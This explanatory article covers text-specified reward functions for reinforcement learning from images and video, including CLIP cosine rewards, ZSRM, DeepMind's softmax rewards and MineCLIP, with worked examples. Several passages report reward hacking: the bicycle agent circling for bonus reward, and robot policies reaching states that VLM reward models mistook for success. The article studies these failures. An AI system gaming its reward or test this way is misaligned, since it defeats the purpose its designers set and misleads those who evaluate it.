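# Text-specified reward functions for learning policies from raw visual observations

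## How a sentence can score an image for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward is usually hand-designed, meaning a person writes a formula to compute it for one task. A text-specified reward replaces the formula with a written description of what the machine should or should not do. A program compares this description with an image or video of what the machine did and returns a score for how well the two agree.

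Scoring an image with a sentence requires a model that can compare the two, and the approach is fairly new. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) credits *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) with the first successful use of such a model to reward a robot arm for a task described in words.

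### The loop, and why pixels make the reward hard to write

At each time step the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of every block and joint on a table. The agent receives an observation, which may be the state itself or only a camera picture of it. A learned rule called the policy uses what the agent observes to choose an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones.

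The agent learns about the task only through the reward. A simulator can often compute this number easily because it already holds the exact coordinates of every object. For a block-stacking task, Mahmoudieh and colleagues' reference reward was 1 at every step at which the yellow block lay within a set horizontal and vertical distance of the red block, and 0 otherwise. This is a state-based reward, and it takes a few lines of code.

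Without the blocks' coordinates, a reward function has only the camera image to work from. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, none of which is the position of a block, and the same stack gives different numbers under different lighting or from another angle. A programmer would first have to find the blocks, and off-the-shelf tools may fail to do so. When Mahmoudieh and colleagues ran Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, on their simulated table, it did not detect the blocks as objects. A photograph of the finished stack could serve as the goal instead, but photographs also include details that don't matter to the task. If the user wants the robot to go to any chair beside a flowering plant, and the goal photograph shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may steer away from a blue chair beside a red flower. A sentence can leave the colours unspecified.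 For the stacking task, Mahmoudieh and colleagues used the sentence "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block".

### How CLIP learns to compare pictures with sentences

The reward function has to turn the sentence and the image into one number. Most of the early work used CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in one common version), and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions.

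The method is contrastive learning, and one training step goes like this. Take a batch of N images with their N captions. Encode everything, and compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N by N table. The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. The N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. For image i with embedding v_i, the similarities to the captions w_1, ..., w_N become probabilities:

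p(caption j | image i) = exp(v_i · w_j / κ) / Σ_k exp(v_i · w_k / κ)

Here all embeddings have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and κ is a temperature learned during training. The loss is low when the true caption gets most of the probability. A second term does the same for picking the right image for each caption, and the total loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 true pairings with roughly a billion false ones.

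"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, describes first training a network to predict the words of each caption, which proved too slow. Many different sentences can accompany the same photograph, so picking the right caption from a set (the contrastive task) is easier than writing it. In the paper's comparison, switching from prediction to the contrastive task made learning about four times as efficient.

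### The plain cosine reward

With the two encoders fixed, the simplest text-specified reward follows at once. For an observation o (an image) and a goal text, a description of the desired state,

r(o) = cos(f_image(o), f_text(goal))

The sentence needs encoding only once. Each new image then requires one pass through the image encoder and one dot product. A new task requires only a new sentence, with no labeled data or task-specific code.

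A toy example with three numbers per embedding in place of 512 shows the arithmetic. Let the goal text "a yellow block on a red block" have the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Suppose three camera frames have these embeddings, each of length 9:

| Frame | Embedding | Dot product with the text | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocks far apart | (7, 4, −4) | 7 + 8 − 8 = 7 | 7/27 ≈ 0.26 |
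| B: blocks side by side | (1, 8, −4) | 1 + 16 − 8 = 9 | 9/27 ≈ 0.33 |
| C: yellow on red | (4, 7, −4) | 4 + 14 − 8 = 10 | 10/27 ≈ 0.37 |

The ranking is right, and an agent that maximises this reward will stack the blocks. But the scores are close together. Placing the yellow block beside the red one already earns 90% of the reward for the finished stack.

Real encoders do not always rank images correctly. Mahmoudieh and colleagues plotted the plain CLIP score for two goals. For an inverted pendulum, the score rose as it should when the pendulum came upright from either side. For a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other but dipped at the closest frame, where it should have peaked. They concluded that CLIP recognises the objects in an image much better than the spatial relations between them.

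### A narrow band of scores

The toy scores lie between 0.26 and 0.37 to resemble the cosines that CLIP produces in practice. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore* and never observed a negative cosine. Their values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the scores over the range from 0 to 1. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports scores clustered around 30 for the image-text pairs of four large datasets, after multiplication by the inverse temperature. If that multiplier is 100, the cap that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP, the cosines are around 0.3.

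The location of the band depends on the model and on which pairs go into the average. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), for example, reports an average image-text cosine near zero for images and captions from the MSCOCO dataset. In all of these measurements, scores stay far from 1, even for good matches. The usual explanation is that image embeddings occupy one narrow cone of the space and text embeddings another, a separation known as the modality gap. The gap exists before training because the two networks start with different random weights, and training does not close it. *Mind the Gap* (2022) links its persistence to low temperatures and to mismatched training data.

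CLIP's training objective does little to spread similarities over the rest of the scale, because the probabilities above depend only on differences between similarities. With a multiplier of 100, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's is already e³, or about 20, times as probable. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that retrieval works well in such a space because matching pairs still score higher than non-matching ones.

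A CLIP score of 0.31 carries almost no information as a reward on its own, because it could mean success for one sentence and failure for another. To be useful, the reward must be higher for the frame with the stacked blocks than for the frame before it. This comparison is harder than the ones CLIP was trained on. In training, a caption was compared with thousands of unrelated photographs, whereas a robot's consecutive frames show the same table with one block a centimetre further to the left. Small differences in score can lead to errors even between quite different things. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) found that one CLIP model classified pictures of insects with 81.2% accuracy when the only options were insects, but with 57.0% accuracy once they added the class names of 19 other groups. They attributed such errors to the small margin between right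 and wrong descriptions.

The absolute level of the reward matters when an episode can end early, because a reward that is always positive then encourages the agent to prolong the episode. If all episodes last equally long, adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the episode normally stops when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to balance it. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the stopping rule before they tested CLIP there. In a study that keeps such a rule, the agent may learn the task because of the rule rather than the sentence.

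### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The stacking reward computed from coordinates is sparse, meaning it is zero until the task succeeds. An agent that starts with random movements may never stack a block by accident, in which case every attempt scores the same and the agent has nothing to learn from. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, name the two problems behind this as exploration, which is choosing what experience to collect, and credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier decisions produced a result. A dense reward eases both problems because it changes along the way. The cosine reward is dense because every frame gets its own score.

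A well-known danger of dense rewards is that an agent can collect them without completing the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard example, from 1998, in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly, and never reached the goal.

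A year later Ng and colleagues, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this side effect. Choose any function Φ that assigns a score, or potential, to each state. Then add to the task reward, at each step from a state s to the next state s′, the amount

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Summing the discounted additions along any path of T steps cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus, so the best policy does not change. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must also not depend on the last action, and it is usually set to zero.

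The toy frames show the cancellation when their cosine scores are used as potentials with γ = 0.99. Moving from frame A to frame B adds 0.99 × 0.333 − 0.259 = 0.071. Moving back adds 0.99 × 0.259 − 0.333 = −0.077, and the discounted total for the round trip is −0.005. Staying at A for the same two steps also gives −0.005, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

The guarantee holds for guidance added to a task reward, which Bahrpeyma distinguishes sharply from replacing the task reward. The plain cosine reward, used alone, is a replacement, so no theorem covers it. If the sentence is vague or the encoder misrepresents the scene, the best policy under the reward may produce the wrong behaviour. A CLIP score can serve in either role, but its errors are much less dangerous when it is used as a potential alongside a true success signal, because they can then slow learning but cannot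 change which policy is best.

### What the reward function takes in and what the policy takes in

The reward function and the policy can take quite different inputs, because training uses both but only the policy runs afterward. A reward computed from images can therefore train a policy that doesn't act on images, and the reverse is also possible.

Rocamonde and colleagues describe their setting as vision-based reinforcement learning, but they use rendered images only to compute the reward. Their algorithm stores each step as a state, an action and a next state. It then renders an image of the state, scores the image with CLIP, attaches the score to the stored step, and trains the policy on the stored states. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly say they do the same in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, and cite Rocamonde and colleagues and two robot-learning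 methods, RoboCLIP and FuRL, as precedents.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues address the harder problem in which the agent has no access to the state, either during training or afterwards. In their comparison runs, the policy still learns from images, but the reward is computed from exact coordinates. On one task, balancing a double pendulum, the plain CLIP reward did slightly better than the hand-designed one. They guess that the hand-designed reward had been tuned for policies that receive the state. If so, the policy's input can affect how good a reward looks.

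A policy that needs exact joint angles and object positions can run only where a simulator or tracking system supplies them. When such a policy succeeds, the experiment shows that the sentence and the encoder gave a usable reward, but it doesn't show whether any policy could have learned the task from pixels.

### Three ways to check the reward

The most direct check, and the common practice, is to train a policy on the text-specified reward and then evaluate it with the true reward, the environment's own measure of success. This requires a task that already has a true reward, but a sentence is most attractive as a reward for tasks that have none. Koussios and colleagues left the simulated humanoid of earlier work out of their experiments for this reason.

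Checking the reward without training a policy takes less compute. Researchers can collect a fixed set of images, have people or the simulator label which ones show the goal, and measure how well the reward separates them, for example with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. Good agreement on these images does not rule out reward hacking, because a policy trained to maximize the reward may reach scenes outside the set that score highly even though the task is not done.

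As a last resort, people can watch the trained agent. Rocamonde and colleagues did this for their humanoid tasks, such as kneeling or doing the splits. A rater watched 100 episodes per task and counted one as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. Watching is slow, which limits how many reward variants researchers can compare. The result also depends on who watches, and the only rater in this study was one of its authors. They warn that their procedure was basic and might be biased, and they published videos so that others could judge.

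## Scoring the goal text against alternative texts in ZSRM and DeepMind's agents

Mahmoudieh and colleagues call their full method the Zero-Shot Reward Model (ZSRM) because a new task needs a sentence but no examples. They built it after a simulated robot arm failed to learn to push, stack or place objects using the plain CLIP score as its reward. On the same three tasks, agents trained with ZSRM did as well as agents whose reward came from exact coordinates. Unlike the plain score, ZSRM trains the encoders further on captions about where objects are, and it gives a reward only when the goal text fits the image better than alternative texts do. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind also used alternative texts but left CLIP's encoders unchanged.

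### Why rewording the sentence does not help

The goal texts for the three failed tasks described a yellow object close to a blue one, a yellow block on top of a red one, and a yellow block to the right of a red one. In each task, both objects are normally in view throughout, so recognising them does not show whether the agent is making progress. The useful part of the reward has to come from the relation between them, which CLIP is poor at scoring.

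Newer and larger encoders have the same weakness. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten CLIP-style models, including one with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the type ZSRM uses. They pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in quarter turns, so the four images differed only in whether one object was left of, right of, above or below the other. The ResNet-50 model's similarity score gave the right relation 27.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model reached 31.1%.

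CLIP's image encoder captures which object is on which side, but the score does not use this information. The encoder first computes a grid of features, with one list of numbers for each patch of the image, and then pools the grid into a single embedding. In the pasted images, the pooled embedding still showed whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other, but on nine of the ten encoders it had lost which object was on which side. A simple formula with no trained parameters could still recover the correct relation from the grid in 81% to 99% of cases. On real photographs of two objects, the pooled embedding did retain the side, but when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right, they found one for only one of the ten encoders. Rephrasing the goal text is therefore unlikely to fix a bad reward for "to the right of".

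There is also a theoretical argument that the problem lies in CLIP's design. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets up a simplified world, a strict subset of the real one, and argues that even there no embedding space of CLIP's kind can have all the desired properties. As Mostajabdaveh and Zhou summarise it, a space that represents spatial relations cannot also represent which objects are present, which attribute belongs to which object, or negation.

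### How ZSRM turns positions into captions

ZSRM takes the positions from inside the encoder, before pooling. The user first supplies the noun phrases that the goal texts will contain, such as "red block" and "yellow block". For each phrase, ZSRM runs Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The last convolutional layer of the image encoder produces a stack of feature maps A^1, ..., A^K, each a coarse grid laid over the image. If y is the score of the image for the phrase, Grad-CAM computes

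α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij  and  H = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight α_k is the average amount by which the score would rise if map k were slightly stronger. H is the heat map, and ReLU sets its negative values to zero. ZSRM takes the hottest point of H as the object's position. The heat maps picked out the correct blocks on the simulated table where the object detector Mask R-CNN had found none.

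A table of rules then converts the positions into sentences. Here x₁ and y₁ are the coordinates of object 1, with x increasing to the right and y upward.

| Caption | Condition on the positions |
|---|---|
| 1 on the left of 2 | x₁ < x₂ |
| 1 on the right of 2 | x₁ > x₂ |
| 1 on top of 2 | \|x₁ − x₂\| < ε₁ and y₂ < y₁ < y₂ + ε₂ |
| 1 below 2 | \|x₁ − x₂\| < ε₁ and y₁ < y₂ < y₁ + ε₂ |
| 1 in between 2 and 3 | x₁ lies between x₂ and x₃ |
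| 1 in front of 2, or behind it | the same comparison as for right and left, seen from a camera on the left |
| 1 close to 2 | distance in the image < ε |
| 1 inside of 2 | distance in the image < a much smaller ε |

The rules need up to three cameras. A front camera is enough for "left", "right", "above", "below" and "between", and a camera on the left shows which object is nearer the front. For "close to" and "inside of", a camera tilted 45 degrees downward shows distance in two directions and can also see into a container.

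Suppose the heat maps place the red block at (100, 40) and the yellow block at (103, 62), with ε₁ = 10 and ε₂ = 30. The horizontal gap is 3 and the yellow block is 22 higher, so the caption is "yellow block on top of red block". Under the rules as written, the same image also satisfies "yellow block on the right of red block", because 103 is greater than 100. A block that the gripper holds just above another also counts as on top of it.

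Mahmoudieh and colleagues used the rules to caption, without human labelling, images from random exploration, in which the arm and the objects started in random places and the arm moved at random. They trained the encoders on these image-caption pairs with CLIP's contrastive loss, starting from CLIP's weights, and mention that training from scratch on the new data also worked well. The wrong captions in a batch describe the same few blocks in other arrangements instead of unrelated photographs, so the encoders can lower the loss only by encoding the arrangement.

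Later results conflict on how far such training can go. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small encoders on artificial images, each a single row of ten pixels with one pixel per object. The encoders learned left and right, and applied them correctly to pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. A greater variety of objects helped the encoders generalize to new pairs much more than a greater variety of positions did. But when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models on about 370,000 natural images, the models averaged 50% on left and right, which is chance. Putting a true spatial relation into every caption made no difference, and fine-tuning an existing CLIP model on 256,000 pairs did not help either. ZSRM's task is closer to the artificial one, because its encoders only have to work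 on one simulated table, with objects the user has named in advance.

The positions and the rules fully determine the captions, so a program could skip the training, run Grad-CAM on every frame and give a reward whenever the rule for the goal relation holds. Mahmoudieh and colleagues do not compare ZSRM with this simpler method. Training might still be worthwhile because averaging over many images can smooth out individual mistakes in the heat maps. Such mistakes are likely because the hottest point is a crude estimate of where an object is. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests, methods that used only the highest-scoring patch were less accurate than a weighted average over all patches.

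### A reward of 1 only when the goal text wins

The retrained encoders again give a dot product for each image and goal text, which could serve directly as the reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that a reward of 0 or 1 worked better. One likely reason is that the dot product gives partial credit, as in the previous section's toy example, where placing a block beside another earned 90% of the reward for a finished stack.

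The obvious way to get a binary reward is to pay 1 when the score exceeds some threshold. But the right threshold differs from sentence to sentence, and finding it takes images of the completed task, which the method is supposed to do without. ZSRM instead scores the image against the goal text and against one or more negative texts, and pays 1 if the goal text has the highest score (the argmax) and 0 otherwise. With image embedding v, goal embedding w_goal and a single negative embedding w_neg, the condition is

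v · w_goal > v · w_neg, or equivalently v · (w_goal − w_neg) > 0

Image features that raise both scores equally, such as the presence of the two blocks or the look of the simulator, cancel out. Zero then serves as the threshold, so nobody has to choose one for each task. The rule table still contains the thresholds ε₁, ε₂ and ε, but a programmer sets them once per relation and can reuse them for every pair of objects.

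The user has to choose the alternative texts, and this choice can determine the reward. The table below shows the three toy frames from the previous section, with invented scores added for two alternatives.

| Frame | Goal text | "a yellow block beside a red block" | "two blocks far apart" | Reward with "beside" only | Reward with both alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocks far apart | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
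| B: blocks side by side | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| C: yellow on red | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |

With "beside" as the only alternative, the agent receives the full reward in frame A, where it has done nothing, because neither text describes the frame and the goal text scores slightly higher. Adding a second alternative that does describe the frame reduces the reward to 0. Adding "a stack of two blocks" could cause the opposite error. If it scored 0.38 in frame C, the agent would receive no reward for the finished stack. A good set of alternatives therefore has to cover the failures the agent is likely to reach without including another description of the goal.

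Comparing texts doesn't help when the encoder can't distinguish what they describe. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests of ordinary CLIP scores also compared texts, and the scores were no better than chance at distinguishing left from right. Without the retraining, the argmax would probably have failed on a task such as placing one block to the right of another. The published learning curves don't show how much each change contributed, because they compare only the plain score with the complete method.

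Later methods use a second text differently. In VLM-RM, the humanoid study by Rocamonde and colleagues, the second text is a neutral description of the scene. Some driving rewards combine weighted scores for desired and undesired texts.

### ZSRM against coordinates, goal images and curiosity

Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained policies on camera images with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied only the reward. They call the state-based reward the oracle.

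Their strongest competitor without coordinates was based on VICE, a method that learns a reward from pictures of the goal. Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced it in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) to address two problems with training a classifier once on images of success and failure. It is unclear which failures to include, and the agent may find states that are wrongly classified as successes. VICE therefore alternates between training the classifier to separate the user's examples of success from the states the current policy visits, and updating the policy to seek states the classifier accepts. A state wrongly accepted in one round becomes a negative example in the next. In the original version, each example had to include the action taken as well as the state, which *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls unnatural for a user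 to provide. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used a simpler form, a binary classifier trained on true goal images against other images, with its output rounded to 0 or 1.

The last method compared was curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations whose outcome it cannot yet predict. This reward uses images but not the goal.

| Reward | Information about the goal | Pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one | Stacking yellow on red | Placing yellow to the right of red |
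|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based oracle | exact positions | learned | learned | learned |
| VICE classifier | goal images | learned | learned | learned |
| Full ZSRM | goal text | learned | learned | learned |
| Plain CLIP score | goal text | failed | failed | failed |
| Curiosity | none | pushed the pucks together, then apart | failed | failed |

On these tasks a sentence worked as well as a set of goal photographs. But each curve averages only three training runs, so the experiment could not have detected a small difference. The tasks were also easy to explore, since the arm worked in a plane and the agent could learn from the oracle's all-or-nothing reward. ZSRM's reward is just as sparse, so the agent would fail with either reward on a task that random movements almost never complete. For stacking, the oracle resembles ZSRM's rule for "on top of", because both require the yellow block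 to lie within a set horizontal and vertical distance of the red one. The match with the oracle shows that ZSRM can recover such a condition from pixels, but doesn't test whether the condition captures everything a person means by "stacked".

The plain CLIP score slightly beat the hand-designed reward on the double inverted pendulum, the task mentioned earlier in which a cart balances two poles joined end to end. The hand-designed reward gave a bonus for staying upright minus penalties for distance and velocity. Mahmoudieh and colleagues guessed that this reward suited policies that receive the exact state, and they also put the result down to chance. The goal suits CLIP because an upright pendulum looks different from a fallen one, and CLIP doesn't have to judge any relation between objects. The rule for ending episodes may also have helped. If episodes ended when the pendulum fell, as they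 do in the usual version of this task, any positive reward would have encouraged balancing, as in CartPole.

### From 18 training tasks to 18 unseen ones

Training a separate policy for every sentence would take a lot of computation, so Mahmoudieh and colleagues also trained one policy that takes the goal text as an input. They first used ZSRM to train a separate policy for each of 18 tasks, which covered three relations (left of, right of and on top of) for each of the six ordered pairs of red, green and yellow blocks. They trained each policy for 200,000 steps and recorded 50 episodes per task. They then trained a single network by imitation to predict the recorded actions from the camera image and CLIP's embedding of the goal text. The 18 test tasks used the same relations but always involved a blue block, which this network had not encountered in text or images.

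For comparison, they trained one policy without any task input and another with only a task number from 0 to 17. On an unseen task, the second policy received the number of the training task whose description had the closest CLIP embedding. For "A blue block on the right of a yellow block", for example, it received the number of the task with a red block on the right of a yellow one. The scores below count the time steps, out of at most 100 per episode, in which the blocks' true positions matched the goal.

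| Input besides the image | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, wider starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Task number | 26.7 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| Goal text | 29.9 | 22.4 | 15.7 |

The policy that received the sentence scored highest throughout, and on unseen tasks it kept three quarters of its training score. But the policy with no task input earned 14.8 on the same unseen tasks, because it had learned to move blocks into typical arrangements and was sometimes right by luck. The sentence therefore added about 7.6 time steps per episode to the score. This is evidence that the policy generalises to new goal texts. It does not test the reward model on new objects, because the policy was not trained further on the unseen tasks and ZSRM computed no rewards for them.

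A single point per object cannot express the object's pose or a state such as a closed door, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues list both as future work in their discussion.

### DeepMind's softmax over many goals

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used frozen CLIP models that had not been trained on images from its environments. The aim was to train one agent that could follow thousands of instructions. With so many goals, each can also serve as an alternative text for the others.

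For an image embedding f(o) and a goal text embedding g(l), the method computes the share of the goal among all the texts l′ in the comparison:

p = exp(f(o) · g(l) / τ) / Σ_l′ exp(f(o) · g(l′) / τ)

This is a softmax with temperature τ, the same formula CLIP uses to pick a caption during training. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. Baumli and colleagues drew the alternatives at random from the set of achievable goals. They kept them fixed throughout training because otherwise the same image could get different rewards at different times.

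The threshold returns in this version, but it applies to a comparison and not to a raw score. With a single alternative text, the condition p > β is the same as

f(o) · g(goal) − f(o) · g(alternative) > τ ln(β / (1 − β))

so β sets the margin by which the goal text must win. At β = 0.5 the margin is zero and the rule is the same as ZSRM's argmax. At β = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the goal must lead by 0.022. Applied to frame A of the toy example with τ = 0.01, the formula gives p = 0.88 when "beside" is the only alternative and p = 0.007 once "two blocks far apart" joins it, so the reward flips here too.

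Adding alternatives also lowers p, even when the goal text still scores highest and the argmax is unchanged. If the goal text leads every alternative by 0.03, p is 0.67 with ten alternatives but only 0.17 with a hundred. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would receive a reward in the first case but not the second, so β has to suit the number of alternatives.

### Results in a virtual house and on a phone screen

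Baumli and colleagues tested the reward in two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. Its three families of tasks are finding an object, lifting an object, and putting an object near another. AndroidEnv is an emulated Android phone, where the agent sees the screen and acts by touching, swiping and typing. The goals there were to open one of ten common apps, such as Gmail or Calculator, or an app from a larger set that added fifty less familiar ones. In both environments the policy received the visual observation and the goal text, and it was trained without the true reward.

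As encoders grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they gave steadily better combinations of precision (the share of rewards given that were deserved) and recall (the share of real successes that earned a reward) on a fixed set of recorded Playhouse episodes. The more accurate encoders also produced agents with higher true reward on goals held out from training. Testing on recorded episodes, which took little compute, thus helped predict which encoder would train the better agent. Larger encoders may not fix spatial goals, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that their larger models also told left from right at near chance.

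Baumli and colleagues compared four goal templates on the phone tasks: "Open [TASK]", "Open the [TASK] app", "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". Agents trained with the more descriptive and specific templates performed better. The researchers attribute this to CLIP having learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows. An instruction such as "open" describes an action, but the reward function has to recognise the action's result.

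In both environments, the true reward rose as training raised the computed reward. A systematic gap remained between them because the CLIP reward made mistakes, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never fell while the computed one kept rising. Because these agents were trained on the CLIP reward, the curves do not show how much better an agent trained directly on the true reward would have done.

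The set-up may have helped to prevent reward hacking. An episode ended as soon as the reward model detected success, so an agent could not collect a mistaken reward repeatedly within one episode. The alternative texts also described goals the agent could reach, and they may have covered many of the situations likely to be mistaken for success. A longer training run could still have led the agent to an error that none of them covered.

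More recent experiments with generative VLMs have run into this problem. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, gave one such model a video and an instruction and asked whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut. The model often answered yes too early, for instance when the robot had only picked the nut up. Across five training runs the computed reward kept rising, but the agents never completed the task. Gumbsch and colleagues then searched for better instructions, using a score that gave a hundred times more weight to rejecting failures than to recognising successes. A higher β shifts the balance in the same direction in Baumli and colleagues' method. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, report that robot policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which are far more capable than the CLIP models of 2023, also found behaviour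 that these models mistook for success.

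## Video and text rewards in Minecraft with MineCLIP

ZSRM and DeepMind's agents scored one image at a time, so their goal texts had to describe something a single picture can show, such as a stacked block or an open app. Many instructions describe behaviour instead. One Minecraft frame may show a cow in the distance, but not whether the player is walking toward it or away from it. MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *MINEDOJO* (2022), scores how well 16 consecutive frames match a sentence.

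Minecraft is a 3D game in which players gather materials, fight monsters and build things, with no fixed goal or score to maximise. MineDojo, a simulator built around the game, includes more than 3,000 tasks written in English. About half are programmatic, meaning a program can check success from the game state. The rest are creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", which have no such check. Only a few of the programmatic tasks have a hand-designed dense reward, because writing one takes so much work.

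### Learning from narrated gameplay

Many Minecraft players post videos in which they narrate their play. Fan and colleagues collected 730,000 of these from YouTube, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, and extended each match to a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they picked a random moment within the passage and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it. This gave 640,000 pairs of clip and text without human labelling. An agent can't directly copy the players' actions because the videos don't record which keys they pressed, but a reward model can be trained on the video and text alone.

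MineCLIP has three parts. CLIP's image encoder turns each of 16 frames into an embedding of 512 numbers, an aggregator combines the 16 embeddings into one for the whole clip, and CLIP's text encoder embeds the sentence. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP's weights, retrained only the last two layers of each encoder, and used the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP.

MineCLIP has two variants, each with a different aggregator for the 16 frame embeddings. The first averages the embeddings, which is fast but ignores their order, so a clip of a player walking up to a cow gets the same score when it runs backward. The second passes the embeddings through two transformer layers, which can use the order.

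### From a probability to a reward

As in DeepMind's method, a softmax over the goal text and a set of alternative texts gives the goal a probability P_G. With N texts in total, guessing would give 1/N. The main reward formula, called DIRECT, pays only for what exceeds chance:

r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0)

Fan and colleagues set the reward to zero below chance because they consider such estimates too uncertain to use. Their second formula, DELTA, pays for the change in the probability since the previous step:

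r_t = P_G,t − P_G,t−1

Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep" and the alternatives are "hunt a sheep", "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow", so chance is 0.25. The cosines below are invented, and the softmax temperature is 0.01.

| Clip | Shear a sheep | Hunt a sheep | Milk a cow | Hunt a cow | P_G | DIRECT | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: empty grass | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.134 | 0 | – |
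| 2: a sheep comes into view | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.476 | 0.226 | 0.342 |
| 3: the sheep stays in view | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.476 | 0.226 | 0 |
| 4: the player shears it | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.870 | 0.620 | 0.394 |

In clip 3 the agent only looks at the sheep, but DIRECT still gives a reward of 0.226. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fan and colleagues used, looking at the sheep forever would give a discounted return of 0.226 / 0.01, or about 23. DELTA gives no reward for looking. Before discounting, its rewards add up to the last probability minus the first, here 0.736, much as in potential-based shaping. But the creative tasks have no task reward, so the shaping guarantee doesn't apply to them.

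DIRECT worked far better than DELTA on tasks with farm animals. Agents succeeded in hunting a cow in 83.5% of episodes with DIRECT and in none with DELTA. They also never succeeded with the raw probability P_G, so subtracting chance and cutting off at zero made a large difference, possibly because the raw probability is always positive and so favours long episodes, as in CartPole. For objects that stand still, such as a portal, agents rewarded with the raw probability tended to stare at the object without going to it. Fan and colleagues therefore used DIRECT for animals and monsters and DELTA for the creative tasks. The reward needed no new code for each task, but a person still had to choose the formula and the alternative texts.

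### Success rates on twelve tasks

Besides the current frame, encoded by MineCLIP's frozen image encoder, the policy received the embedding of the goal text, a compass reading, the agent's coordinates and previous action, and the types of the blocks immediately around the agent. It chose among 89 actions for moving, turning the camera, attacking and using the item in hand. Klissarov and colleagues call MineCLIP's reward non-Markovian because it depends on a sequence of observations. The policy received only the latest frame, so two moments with identical inputs could receive different rewards.

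Fan and colleagues trained one policy for each group of four tasks. They alternated PPO with self-imitation, in which the policy learns to copy its own best past episodes. Early policies switched actions so rapidly that the view jittered, unlike in human videos, which badly degraded MineCLIP's scores. They fixed this by adding a loss term that penalised abrupt changes in the policy's choices.

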